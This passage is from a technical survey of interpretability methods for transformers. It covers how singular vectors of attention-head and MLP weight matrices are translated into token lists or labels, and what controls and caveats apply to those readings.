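| Molina | GPT-2 small, all 36 heads in layers 0, 5 and 11 | By eye | Readable heads: none in layer 0, one in layer 5, nine in layer 11 |
| Ferrando and Voita | Llama 2 7B, 4 heads | By eye, for selected directions | Most lists fit the kind of text that activates the head |
| Campregher and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 2 heads; Pythia 6.9B, 3 heads | Token lists, and the heads' effects on different categories of fact | Effects depend on the category, more so in Pythia |
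| Gentile and colleagues | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, all 64 heads in the last four layers | A language model's ratings from 1 to 5, and matching images | Coherent labels that mostly fit the images |
| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, all 512 heads | How well a label predicts which texts activate the direction | Some near-perfect scores, many zeros |

### Early, middle and last layers

Millidge and Black found the most readable directions in roughly layers 15 to 22, and few in layers as early as layer 5. They measured this on MLP matrices, so the same pattern in attention heads is only an impression. The readable directions in early layers often concern grammar or spelling, such as adverbs ending in "-ly", pronouns, numbers and fragments of words.

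Molina's results for GPT-2 small agree with other work about the early layers. The only readable head in layer 5 mixed politics with chemistry. But the last layer was by far the best of the three in Molina's test, which conflicts with other findings. In the comments on the 2022 post, a co-author remarked that directions often become strange or meaningless in the final layer, and Elhelo and Geva also found fewer heads with a describable pattern there.

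Part of the conflict may come from different standards for what counts as readable. Four of the nine readable heads in Molina's last layer deal with punctuation, formatting, letters and numbers, or the beginnings and endings of words. Another returns roughly the token it reads. Someone looking for topics could reasonably have rejected all five. The other four cover gender words, place names, people's names, and jobs and industries. Molina also skipped layers 6 to 10, so the best layer may well come before the last.

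Molina's rule for choosing signs probably helped too. For each singular term, it keeps the sign that brings the write direction closest to some token's embedding, which tends to select the more readable end and leaves the other untested. But Molina also translated the read directions, which gives more information than a topic alone. In the head for jobs and industries, "Dairy" on the read side goes with "USDA" (the US Department of Agriculture) on the write side, "engine" with "drivers" and "trading" with "Sales".

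An unreadable head can still have a simple function. Molina passed 100 common nouns through the OV matrices of the same layers, and most heads in layer 0 seemed to return the noun itself. For example, "time" gave "time" and "Time". This is weak evidence of copying because Molina added each head's output to the noun's own embedding before looking for the nearest tokens, so a head that wrote almost nothing would also have seemed to return the noun.

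In the same experiment, the last-layer heads with the longest output vectors were those that promoted "the", "and" and the comma, so a head can write strongly without promoting words on a particular topic.

Early layers also look less readable than they are because the unembedding suits late layers best. Cho and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling each direction from the texts that activate it. In layer 2 of Llama 3.2 1B, they found a head whose strongest read direction responds to phrases about when something starts or how long it lasts, and the label predicted the activating texts perfectly. A token list might have missed this pattern, since "effective date" and "for a period of" have no obvious words in common.

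### Topics and operations

Before looking at any token lists, Ferrando and Voita measured how much each head contributed to the residual stream on various kinds of text, and picked heads that contributed little in general but a lot on one kind. Most of the lists matched the kind of text their head was picked for, though the selection method didn't guarantee this. A head in layer 17 that is active on code has one direction for variable names such as "userId" and "className", another for Apple's software, and others for Java and Android. A second code head, in layer 19, writes variants of "return" and "function". A head in layer 23 that is active on other languages has a direction for Chinese characters and Cyrillic word endings, and another for bits of Italian and French.

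This agreement is stronger evidence than a readable list alone, because the two measurements are independent. But the evidence covers selected directions in four of the model's 1,024 heads, and Ferrando and Voita claim only that some of the specialised heads are readable. One of the four, a layer 13 head that is active on languages other than English, fits less well because one of its lists is mostly about Australia, with "Queensland" and "Sydney" near the top.

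Themes can also help explain why a finding fails to generalise. Campregher and colleagues discuss a head in Pythia 1.4B, identified earlier by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, that helps the model name a country's real capital when the prompt gives a false one. The head was much less useful for other kinds of fact, and its singular vectors were strongly geographical.

Campregher and colleagues extended this to prompts with a false statement, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, followed by a request for the same fact. The heads helped more with some categories of knowledge than others, and this variation was larger in Pythia 6.9B than in GPT-2 small. They conclude that heads specialise more as models grow, but this is tentative because they compared only two models, which also had different training data.

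They also found that these heads suppress copying from the prompt in general, including when the prompt states the correct fact, so the heads aren't detecting falsehoods. One of them is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, the copy suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied.

A list of write tokens can't reveal this kind of operation. If a direction's list consists of countries, for example, it looks the same whether the head copies country names or suppresses them, because the difference lies in how the write direction lines up with the read direction. A head like number 3 in GPT-2 medium, whose topics are clear but unrelated, might therefore perform one consistent operation on all of them. Checking this would require comparing the head's inputs with its outputs, as in Molina's pairs or a token-to-token table.

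### Labels from concepts and from text

CLIP's image side has no vocabulary, so Gentile and colleagues describe each write direction as a sum of a few phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of concepts. They choose the phrases one at a time. If $r$ is the part of the direction that the phrases chosen so far don't explain, and $S$ is the set of those phrases, a candidate with vector $c$ gets the score

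$$r \cdot c \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} c\cdot s .$$

The first part rewards phrases that explain something new. The second rewards phrases that resemble the ones already chosen, so it doesn't apply to the first phrase. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. After each choice, the method recalculates the weights of all the phrases, keeping them non-negative.

Some directions have very clear themes. One combines "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". A third is about pairs of things, with "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", a more abstract concept than most token lists contain.

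The coherence ratings for these phrases are weak evidence by themselves, because the second part of the score favours phrases that go together, which could make a meaningless direction look more coherent than it is. Gentile and colleagues therefore retrieved the images that best matched each direction and had a second model judge whether they fitted the phrases. The images mostly fitted, and did so best in the last layer. Replacing the last layer's directions with the sums of phrases hardly affected CLIP's ability to classify images. Even 50 phrases didn't reproduce every direction perfectly, so some of what the heads write has no good description in the database.

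They then used the labels to decide which directions to remove. On images of birds against the wrong background, such as a land bird over water, removing the directions with labels about backgrounds raised accuracy from 73.5 to 82.7 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 72.0. The labels were much less useful for making the model avoid sexual or violent content. When the search text was unsafe, the matching safe image appeared among the top ten results 29.5 per cent of the time, up from 29.3 per cent before the change. A model trained for this purpose reached 46.3 per cent.

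Cho and colleagues tested far more heads, taking the top three singular terms of each head's OV and QK matrices and treating the two ends of every direction as separate features, 12,288 in all. For each feature, a program searched 5 million tokens of text for the 16 strongest activations, and a language model wrote a label from them. They then tested whether the label could be used to pick out 8 activating texts from a set of 28. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of picks that were correct with the share of activating texts found, and equals 1 for a perfect result.

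One head in layer 11 has a read direction for Christmas with a score of 0.93 and another for pumpkin spice and Halloween with 0.96. These labels describe what a head responds to, which can differ from what it writes. Cho and colleagues point out that the same head also has directions unrelated to holidays, so calling it a holiday head would be misleading.

Cho and colleagues report a score of 0.143 for random guessing, but this baseline is easy to beat, because answering "activating" for all 28 texts would score 0.44. Many directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that these may have abstract functions that are hard to put into words, but they may also have no single meaning. High scores don't prove that a direction has a single meaning either, because, as Cho and colleagues warn, earlier work found that automatic labelling can produce plausible explanations even for random features.

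Another of their results, which doesn't depend on labels, is that words that strongly influence the model's answers, such as the names of famous people, tend to have large projections onto the top read directions. This suggests that heads read more from informative words. But a longer residual stream vector has larger projections onto most directions, so random directions would be a useful comparison.

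### Word counts have readable directions too

A commenter on Millidge and Black's post pointed out that meaningful clusters can be found without a neural network. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each document. Each cell contains the number of times the word appears in the document, with less weight for common words. The SVD of this table also has readable directions, at least after a varimax rotation. The commenter recalled a paper that found opposites at the two ends of a direction, but could not find it.

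A tiny example shows why this works. Let the rows be "flame", "smoke", "wicket" and "batsman", and let the columns be two documents about fires and two about cricket:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 2 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The first word direction consists of "flame" and "smoke" in equal parts, and the second of "wicket" and "batsman". The third gives "flame" and "smoke" opposite signs. The SVD therefore finds a fire topic, a cricket topic and a contrast within the fire topic, using only which words appear together.

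The objection matters for GPT-2 because training tends to give similar vectors to tokens that appear in similar contexts. A direction that points towards such a group has a readable list of tokens, whatever the head does with it. Another commenter noticed that the first few main directions of the token embeddings, which don't involve any attention head, are also readable, though later ones quickly become less so.

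A list of fire words therefore isn't evidence that a head processes the meaning of fire. But while word statistics can explain why the words in a list belong together, they don't explain why a particular head writes in that direction. For example, they don't explain why head 10 specialises in writing and head 8 in places, or why the code heads in Llama 2 have lists about code.

The commenter also suggested testing this by layer, since clusters in early layers might resemble those from word counts, while later layers might contain relationships that the counts miss. Millidge and Black had described many early clusters as loose associations, such as words common in sports articles. One could compare each layer's lists with the clusters from a word-count table and see whether the overlap falls with depth.

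### Controls for a readable list

At a minimum, a readable list shows that a direction points towards tokens with something in common. To support a stronger claim, the lists have to be more readable than suitable comparison lists:

| Comparison lists | What it would mean if they were just as readable |
|---|---|
| Completely random directions | Sorting the vocabulary is enough to produce topics |
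| Random weighted sums of all the token vectors | The arrangement of the token vectors is enough |
| Randomly rotated axes within the head's own write space | The head may have a topic, but the SVD's axes aren't special |

Millidge and Black's test with random Gaussian matrices covers only the first comparison. It rules out the simplest explanation but doesn't answer the word-count objection. Completely random directions weight every part of the residual stream equally, whereas heads may give more weight to the parts where tokens differ most. Random weighted sums of token vectors also give more weight to those parts, so they are a fairer test of the objection.

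Rotating the axes would test a head's broad theme separately from its sub-themes. Head 10 should still be about reading and writing after the rotation. If its directions for recordings and newspapers were no longer distinct, that would be some evidence that the SVD's choice of axes helps make the sub-themes readable.

A separate test should check whether heads have themes at all. A rater could see several lists from one head and one from another head in the same layer, and try to pick the odd one out. In all these tests, the rater shouldn't know where a list comes from, because people easily find themes they expect. An automatic labeller needs the same controls. If the method searches for coherent phrases, the controls should include the same search.

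Gentile and colleagues also tested the method on a case where the right answer was known in advance. They trained CLIP further on images of flowers, pets or birds and decomposed the change in each OV matrix. A language model judged most of the directions to be relevant to the new subject. Their labels included "alpine flowers" for the flower images, "english bulldog" for the pets and "chiffchaff" for the birds. The method can therefore recover the subject of recent training, at least when that training is narrow and covers a single subject.

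## What do the singular vectors of MLP matrices show?

An MLP layer already has natural pieces, its neurons. In the original design, and leaving out bias terms, the layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_a f(w_a \cdot x)\; o_a .$$

Here $w_a$ is the read direction of neuron $a$ (its row of $W_{in}$), and $o_a$ is its write direction (its column of $W_{out}$). Vocabulary projection works on $o_a$ as it does on any other write direction. Geva and colleagues introduced this way of interpreting neurons in 2022, and Dar and colleagues soon extended it to other weights.

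Millidge and Black tried Dar and colleagues' code and concluded that the published examples were cherry-picked. Most neurons they looked at had lists that mixed unrelated subjects, though they were browsing and did not keep a count. Such mixing would be expected if a layer handles more properties than it has neurons, because each neuron then has to help handle several properties and each property has to use several neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes interpretable features as typically combining extremely many neurons.

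Researchers disagree about whether neurons are the wrong unit. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

Singular vectors are an obvious candidate for the right combinations of neurons. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) plots the 100 smallest singular values of both MLP matrices in every layer of GPT-2 small. None is zero, so these matrices have full rank. A full-rank MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium has 1,024 singular directions in the residual stream, compared with 64 for a head. Those 1,024 directions span the whole residual stream, so only the individual directions and their singular values carry information about the layer.

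### Labelling by hand and with GPT-3

Millidge and Black translated the read directions of $W_{in}$ and the write directions of $W_{out}$ into tokens. Single directions often had a clear meaning, but a whole MLP seldom had a theme the way an attention head does. In one block, for example, a direction about politics was followed by one about online business. They attribute the lack of a theme to GPT-2 medium having only 24 MLPs to cover every subject, compared with 384 heads.

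Readable directions also continue further down the spectrum in MLPs than in attention heads. They stop by about the 100th direction in MLPs and before the 50th in heads. About nine-tenths of the MLP directions still have no readable list of tokens. Either the model does little with those directions or tokens describe them poorly.

The two labelling exercises differed in several ways:

| | By hand | With GPT-3 |
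|---|---|---|
| Matrices | $W_{in}$ in GPT-2 medium | $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ in GPT-2 small, medium and large |
| Directions per matrix | 40, or 960 in total | 30 |
| Test for "readable" | About 70 to 80 per cent of the tokens share a theme | One prompt proposes a theme and a second prompt accepts it |
| Change with depth | Rises almost steadily | Often rises from about 40–50 to 80–90 per cent |
| Change along the spectrum | Low for the first direction, then high, then falling | Flat, at about 70–80 per cent |

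The hand labelling took about six hours, or 20 to 25 seconds per direction. A threshold of 70 to 80 per cent means that 11 or 12 of the 15 words in a list must fit a theme, but the labeller has to decide what the theme is before counting. Millidge and Black rejected lists with two clear themes as well as doubtful cases. The doubtful cases were most common in early layers, where the words often seemed loosely related but had no subject that could be named. A more generous labeller would therefore have found that the share of directions with a clear theme rose less steeply with depth.

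GPT-3's results also showed a rise, so the strict rule can't fully explain it. But both methods relied on token lists, which work best for late layers, so neither can show whether early directions are really less meaningful.

The disagreement along the spectrum is more serious, and Millidge and Black call it a major inconsistency. The prompts suggest a cause for part of it. The first worked example given to GPT-3 is a list containing "the", "and", "of" and several punctuation marks, and the model answer is that most of the words are prepositions. That is almost exactly what the first singular vector of a matrix tends to look like. GPT-3 was therefore shown that such a list counts as readable, while the human labellers counted it as unreadable. (It isn't even a correct description of the list.)

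GPT-3's tendency to invent themes is a likelier cause of the missing decline at the other end. Millidge and Black found that too many positive examples in the prompt made it explain lists that plainly had no theme, and too many negative ones made it reject everything. It also copied themes from the examples, so including one about fire made it describe other lists as being about fire. They settled on mostly negative examples and added the second prompt as a check, but thought the results were still biased towards "readable". This bias would matter most for weak lists, which are more common further down. GPT-3's labels also stopped at the 30th direction, so they missed the last part of the range in which the human labels declined.

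They had no correct labels to check against, and sometimes preferred GPT-3's label to their own. Testing both prompts on a mix of lists from random directions and lists from singular vectors would show how much of the 70 to 80 per cent comes from the labeller rather than the vectors.

Davis Brown, who had worked on the SVD of image networks, commented on the post that the top direction was less interpretable in those networks too. In one network, it responded to something like fur or hair, a texture that many image classes share. This resembles the common-token direction in GPT-2, since both respond to features that most inputs share. Brown also found that singular directions were sometimes clearer than neurons.

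### The nonlinearity works neuron by neuron

A readable singular vector of $W_{in}$ is not necessarily something the layer computes with. The function $f$ acts on each neuron separately, whereas a singular term spreads its output over many neurons. Take two neurons with the rows $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, and let $f$ be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$W_{in} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

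The read directions are the two axes, with singular values of about 2.83 and 1.41. The first raises both neurons equally, and the second raises one neuron and lowers the other. Now add one unit along the second read direction to three different inputs:

| Input before | Neurons before | Neurons after | Change in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | $o_1$ |
| $(1,0)$ | $(2,2)$ | $(3,1)$ | $o_1 - o_2$ |
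| $(-1,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | none |

The same addition has three different effects, depending on how much of the first direction the input already contains. So we can't say what the second singular vector does on its own, even though it is perpendicular to the first. The neurons don't interfere with each other this way, because each neuron's contribution depends only on its own dot product with the input.

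Sharkey's *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) uses a modifier vector $m(x)$ to express the problem. It contains each neuron's output divided by its input, so the layer's neurons are $m(x) \odot W_{in}x$. The left singular vectors of $W_{in}$ are one candidate for the "default" output features, and $m(x)$ changes them separately for each input. In the example, $m(x)$ is $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ for the last three inputs. Finding $m(x)$ requires running the network, so one can't tell from the weights alone which version of a singular vector a text will produce.

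The output matrix is easier to interpret because no nonlinearity follows it. If $h$ is the list of neuron outputs, the layer writes exactly $\sum_i \sigma_i (v_i \cdot h)\, u_i$, where the $v_i$ are now patterns over neurons. The write directions $u_i$ are therefore axes of the layer's output. We still can't tell from $W_{out}$ alone which inputs trigger a given direction, because that depends on $h$.

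The terms of the $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ decompositions don't correspond to each other either. The fifth term of $W_{in}$ outputs a pattern over neurons and the fifth term of $W_{out}$ takes one as input, but nothing in training makes the two patterns match. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) also decomposes the two matrices separately, after folding the biases into them.

### Bilinear MLPs

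One way out is to build a layer without the troublesome function. A bilinear MLP is a gated MLP with the Swish removed, so it multiplies two linear readings of the input:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{down}\,\big(W_{gate}\,x \odot W_{up}\,x\big).$$

The layer is still nonlinear, since doubling $x$ quadruples the output. But products of linear readings are much easier to handle than Swish or ReLU. Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, decompose such a layer as follows:

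1. Choose an output direction $u$, such as a token's row of the unembedding.
2. Let $g_a$ and $w_a$ be neuron $a$'s rows in $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$, and $o_a$ its column in $W_{down}$. The amount the layer writes along $u$ is $\sum_a (u \cdot o_a)(g_a \cdot x)(w_a \cdot x)$.
3. Collect the weights into one symmetric $d \times d$ matrix, so that this amount equals $x^T Q x$:

$$Q = \tfrac12 \sum_a (u \cdot o_a)\,\big(g_a w_a^T + w_a g_a^T\big).$$

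4. Find the eigenvectors $v_i$ of $Q$ and their eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Since $Q$ is symmetric, the eigenvectors are perpendicular, and

$$u \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (v_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

Each eigenvector now has an effect that doesn't depend on the others. The formula is exact for every input and covers the whole layer from input to output. It also removes the neuron-rescaling problem of gated MLPs, because moving a factor between a neuron's row and its column leaves $Q$ unchanged.

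Because of the square, inputs along $v_i$ and $-v_i$ have the same effect. If fire words lie along $v_i$ and ice words along $-v_i$, the layer responds equally to both. In the SVD of an attention head, by contrast, opposite inputs produce opposite outputs.

An exact decomposition can still return mixtures. Suppose a neuron multiplies the first coordinate of a two-dimensional input by the second, so that it responds when two properties occur together. Its matrix and decomposition are

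$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

The eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two properties. A token list for the first eigenvector would therefore mix words for both properties, and a reader would have to look at both eigenvectors to see that the neuron responds to a combination.

Pearce and colleagues found that few eigenvectors matter in trained bilinear layers, in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They used the weights to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, and to identify small circuits in a language model. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), reports that the eigenvectors became more interpretable when training included noise and weight decay, which penalises large weights. Researchers could therefore choose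 training methods that make a layer easier to interpret.

Every output direction has its own $Q$, so one has to choose which directions to analyze. For language models, Pearce and colleagues also take input and output features from trained sparse dictionaries. The method then needs text again, to train the dictionaries, but the weights still determine how the input features combine into the output features.

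The main obstacle is that the method requires a model with bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues call these layers a drop-in replacement that does better at language modelling than ReLU layers and only slightly worse than SwiGLU. But the model families that researchers most want to understand use SwiGLU, and the formula isn't exact for them.

### Detectors and effectors

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) studies ordinary MLPs and proposes singular terms as an alternative to trained dictionaries. ICML 2026 made it a spotlight paper, a status given to the top 2.2 per cent of 23,918 submissions (Heidelberg University, *ICML 2026*, 2026).

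One method uses SVD to split the MLP's projection matrices into rank-one terms called Detector-Effector Units. The detector is a unit's read direction, and the effector is its write direction, which is interpreted as carrying the meaning of the output. A second step, Subspace Contribution Analysis, estimates how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction.

For a single matrix, the pairing of detector and effector is exact. For the output matrix, one can write the direct contribution of unit $i$ to the logit of token $t$, up to the final normalisation, as

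$$\sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot h)\,(w_t \cdot u_i),$$

where $w_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding. The factor $\sigma_i$ and the dot product $w_t \cdot u_i$ come from the weights, but $h$ comes from running the model on a text. A method of this kind needs no training, but it does need inputs. Its detector is also a pattern over neurons, which has no token list of its own. A detector in $W_{in}$ does have a token list, but its effector is a pattern over neurons, which $f$ then changes.

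Xue and Andrzejak compare their method with sparse autoencoders and cross-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that an ordinary transcoder predicts the output of one MLP, while a cross-layer transcoder also predicts contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs. Xue and Andrzejak object that both kinds of trained dictionary require a lot of computation and only approximate the model. They report finding the dominant pathways in the GPT-2 family with orders of magnitude less computation.

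The gain in speed is believable, because the SVD of an MLP matrix takes one standard computation, while a transcoder has to be trained on text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer for Qwen-3 models. At GPT-2 medium's width, a transcoder of that size would have about 336 million weights to train for each layer, forty times as many as the MLP it is meant to explain.

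Singular terms are faithful to the weight matrix in that they add up to it exactly, which no trained dictionary can match. Any other exact way of splitting the matrix, including splitting it into neurons, has the same property. The example with two neurons shows that the terms can add up exactly without being the units in which the layer computes.

Trained dictionaries have the opposite weakness. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a transcoder may predict a layer's output accurately without using the same internal mechanism. A transcoder does learn a replacement for the whole layer, including the nonlinearity, so each of its features has a read direction and a write direction that belong together. The company Goodfire attempts to combine the advantages of both approaches by training a decomposition of the parameters themselves.

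Such claims are easier to check in a model whose correct decomposition is known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses one in which the MLP output is a sum of a few vectors, one for each active neuron. A transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower than that of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer's output, and its vectors were closer to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity 52.6 per cent higher, so training on the layer's input as well as its output helped. Comparing singular vectors with the true vectors in the same model would test their faithfulness better than showing that they reconstruct the weights.

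Xue and Andrzejak used GPT-2, whose MLPs have no gate, and this also limits the result. In a gated MLP, the units would depend on the arbitrary scale of each neuron.

### Directions from blocks of neurons

Gemma-2-2B, a 2024 model from Google, has gated MLPs. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested whether the strongest singular vectors of its matrices are directions that the layers use on real text. In each of the model's 26 layers, $W_{down}$ has 9,216 columns, one per neuron. Manvi and Tajreen split the columns into blocks of neighbouring neurons (512 by default), ran an SVD on each block, and kept its top two terms. For comparison, they took the same number of directions from the SVD of the whole matrix.

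For a unit vector $u$, the score is the average share of the layer's actual output $y$ that lies along it,

$$\text{average of } \frac{(y \cdot u)^2}{\|y\|^2},$$

minus the same quantity for a random direction. The averages cover 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text:

| Layer | Blocks of neurons | Whole matrix | Longest single columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
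| 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.000 |

At layer 6, the average block direction captured nearly seven times as much of the output as the average whole-matrix direction. At layer 12, even the longest single-neuron columns did slightly better than the SVD of the whole matrix. The last layer was the only one where the blocks had no advantage. This is direct evidence that the strongest directions in the weights need not carry most of the output.

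The advantage of the blocks is smaller than it looks, though. The default settings give 18 blocks and 36 directions. If those directions were perpendicular and each captured a tenth of the output, together they would capture more than three times the whole. The block directions must therefore overlap heavily, and many are probably near-copies. The whole-matrix directions are perpendicular, so their shares can be added, and 36 of them at 0.016 each would cover nearly 60 per cent of the output.

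Manvi and Tajreen also chose the best eight block directions for each token and measured how much of the output they explain together. At layer 6, these explained about 54 percentage points more than random directions did, and taking more than one or two terms per block hardly improved the result. Manvi and Tajreen gave no such figure for the whole-matrix directions, so the blocks may just repeat one dominant direction. The score also doesn't subtract the layer's average output, so a direction that the layer writes for every token counts as much as one that varies with the text.

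The blocks are also arbitrary, because reordering the neurons puts different ones in each block without changing the model or the write directions of the whole matrix. Shuffling the neurons and repeating the test would show whether the same directions reappear.

A separate experiment added a multiple of each write direction to the residual stream and compared the resulting changes in the logits with the direction's token scores. For $W_{down}$, the rank correlation was between about −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, 0.35 to 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and 0.91 in the last. The high final value is expected, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after that layer. The low early values show that, in this model, an early direction's token list is almost no help in predicting its eventual effect on the output. This probably applies to any direction, not just to singular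 vectors.

Manvi and Tajreen work at a small company, Aquin Labs, and studied only this model. They report that all 182 matrices they examined passed their tests, but they designed the tests themselves, and some are lenient. A correlation of 0.05 was enough to pass the steering test, and that test didn't count for the first six layers. The program also tried several block sizes and kept the best passing result. Manvi and Tajreen don't claim that the directions have meanings a person could name.

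The raw $W_{up}$ matrices failed, and passed only after Manvi and Tajreen multiplied each neuron's row by the average output of its gate, $\bar g$. One of their fallback versions goes further and multiplies through to the output:

$$W_{down}\,\mathrm{diag}(\bar g)\,W_{up} .$$

This $d \times d$ matrix reads from the residual stream and writes back to it, like a head's OV matrix, so its SVD pairs each read direction with a write direction in the same space. Reordering the neurons doesn't change it, and neither does moving a scale factor from a neuron's row in $W_{up}$ to its column in $W_{down}$. But it fixes every gate at its average, which poorly describes a neuron that is nearly off for most tokens and strongly on for a few.

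## Why are query-key matrices harder to read?

Millidge and Black also tried to translate the singular vectors of GPT-2's QK matrices into tokens, but never got lists that made sense. They suspected that attention often depends on syntax or position rather than on what words mean. For example, an induction head attends to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token. It does this for any token, so a list of twenty words can't describe the pattern.

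A head that always attends to the previous token can match positions regardless of the tokens there, because GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Projecting a position direction onto the vocabulary still ranks every token, but the ranking reflects only accidental overlaps between position vectors and token vectors.

This explanation doesn't fit the copy suppression head in GPT-2 small, which matches a predicted token with the same token in the context and so depends on which word is there. Its token lists could still be poor, because it treats thousands of words alike. In the extreme case, a QK matrix that compares tokens equally along all 64 of its dimensions has 64 equal singular values, so the SVD can return any orthogonal axes for those dimensions.

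A QK matrix also has no write directions. In the score $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j$, each $u_k$ reads from the attending token (the query) and each $v_k$ reads from the attended token (the key), so the unembedding is poorly suited to interpreting either. This can't be the main problem, though, because the directions of $W_{in}$ are also read directions, and many of them had readable token lists.

### A different matrix for every distance

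Rotary position embeddings also make query-key matrices harder to read, because the matrix between the two tokens becomes $W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K$, which changes with the distance between them. For example, suppose a head has two dimensions, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ both equal the identity, and the rotation is 30 degrees per token. If the query and key tokens have the same residual stream vector of length one, their score is 1 at distance zero, 0.5 at distance two, 0 at distance three and −1 at distance six. A token list from $W_Q^T W_K$ describes only distance zero, where a token attends to itself.

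Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, left query and key connections out of their analysis of rotary models for this reason. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found a way around it, which is to move the rotation out of the matrix and into the tokens. Let $R_i$ be the rotation for position $i$, so that $R_{j-i} = R_i^T R_j$. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have full rank, there are vectors $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde x_j$ with

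$$W_Q\,\tilde x_i = R_i W_Q\, x_i, \qquad W_K\,\tilde x_j = R_j W_K\, x_j .$$

One solution is to replace the query input $x_i$ with $\tilde x_i = W_Q^{+} R_i W_Q\, x_i$, and to transform the key input the same way using $W_K$. The score is then exactly $\tilde x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\,\tilde x_j$, so one SVD per head is enough for every distance. But the singular vectors now apply to the rotated vectors, which differ from what earlier layers wrote, so the method is useful for analysing actual text but is little help with token lists.

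Some positional information isn't in the QK matrix. Rotary embeddings encode only the distance between tokens, but *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) shows that attention in models that use them also depends on absolute position. One cause is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens divide their attention among more candidates. The other is the residual stream at the first token, since that token can attend only to itself.

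### Projecting activations instead of tokens

The alternative is to drop the vocabulary and project what the model actually computes onto the singular vectors. Let $r$ be the residual stream vector at the query and $s$ the one at the key. The SVD splits their score into

$$\ell(r,s) = \sum_k (r\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot s).$$

A term is large and positive if the query's component along $u_k$ and the key's component along $v_k$ are both large in magnitude and have the same sign. The SVD's arbitrary signs don't affect the term because they cancel within it.

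The raw score can mislead, because softmax ignores anything that all the keys have in common. Suppose a query has three possible keys and only two terms matter:

| | Key A | Key B | Key C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second term | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Attention | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first term is the larger part of key A's score, but it has no effect on where the head attends. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore use relative attention, which is the score minus the average score of the other keys. With $m$ keys,

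$$\tilde\ell_j = \ell_j - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\ell_i .$$

For key A this gives 3, which comes entirely from the second term. Relative attention splits over the singular vectors in the same way as the raw score, except that $s_j$ minus the average of the other keys' vectors replaces $s$.

If a key gets more than an equal share $1/m$ of the attention, its relative attention is always positive. Its exponential $e^{\ell_j}$ must exceed the average of the other keys' exponentials, which is at least the exponential of their average score, so $\ell_j$ exceeds that average score. But a key with positive relative attention can still get less than an equal share. With scores of 1, 3 and −3, the first key has a relative attention of 1 but gets only 12 per cent of the attention, because the second key gets 88 per cent.

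### Few terms carry the score

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, ran GPT-2 small on 256 IOI prompts and split the raw scores in this way. They looked at cases where a head put more than half of its attention on one token, excluding the first token in the prompt. For each case, they set aside the largest possible group of terms that added up to zero or less and counted the rest. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often just 2 or 3. The count was also low on the opening words of 256 texts unrelated to IOI.

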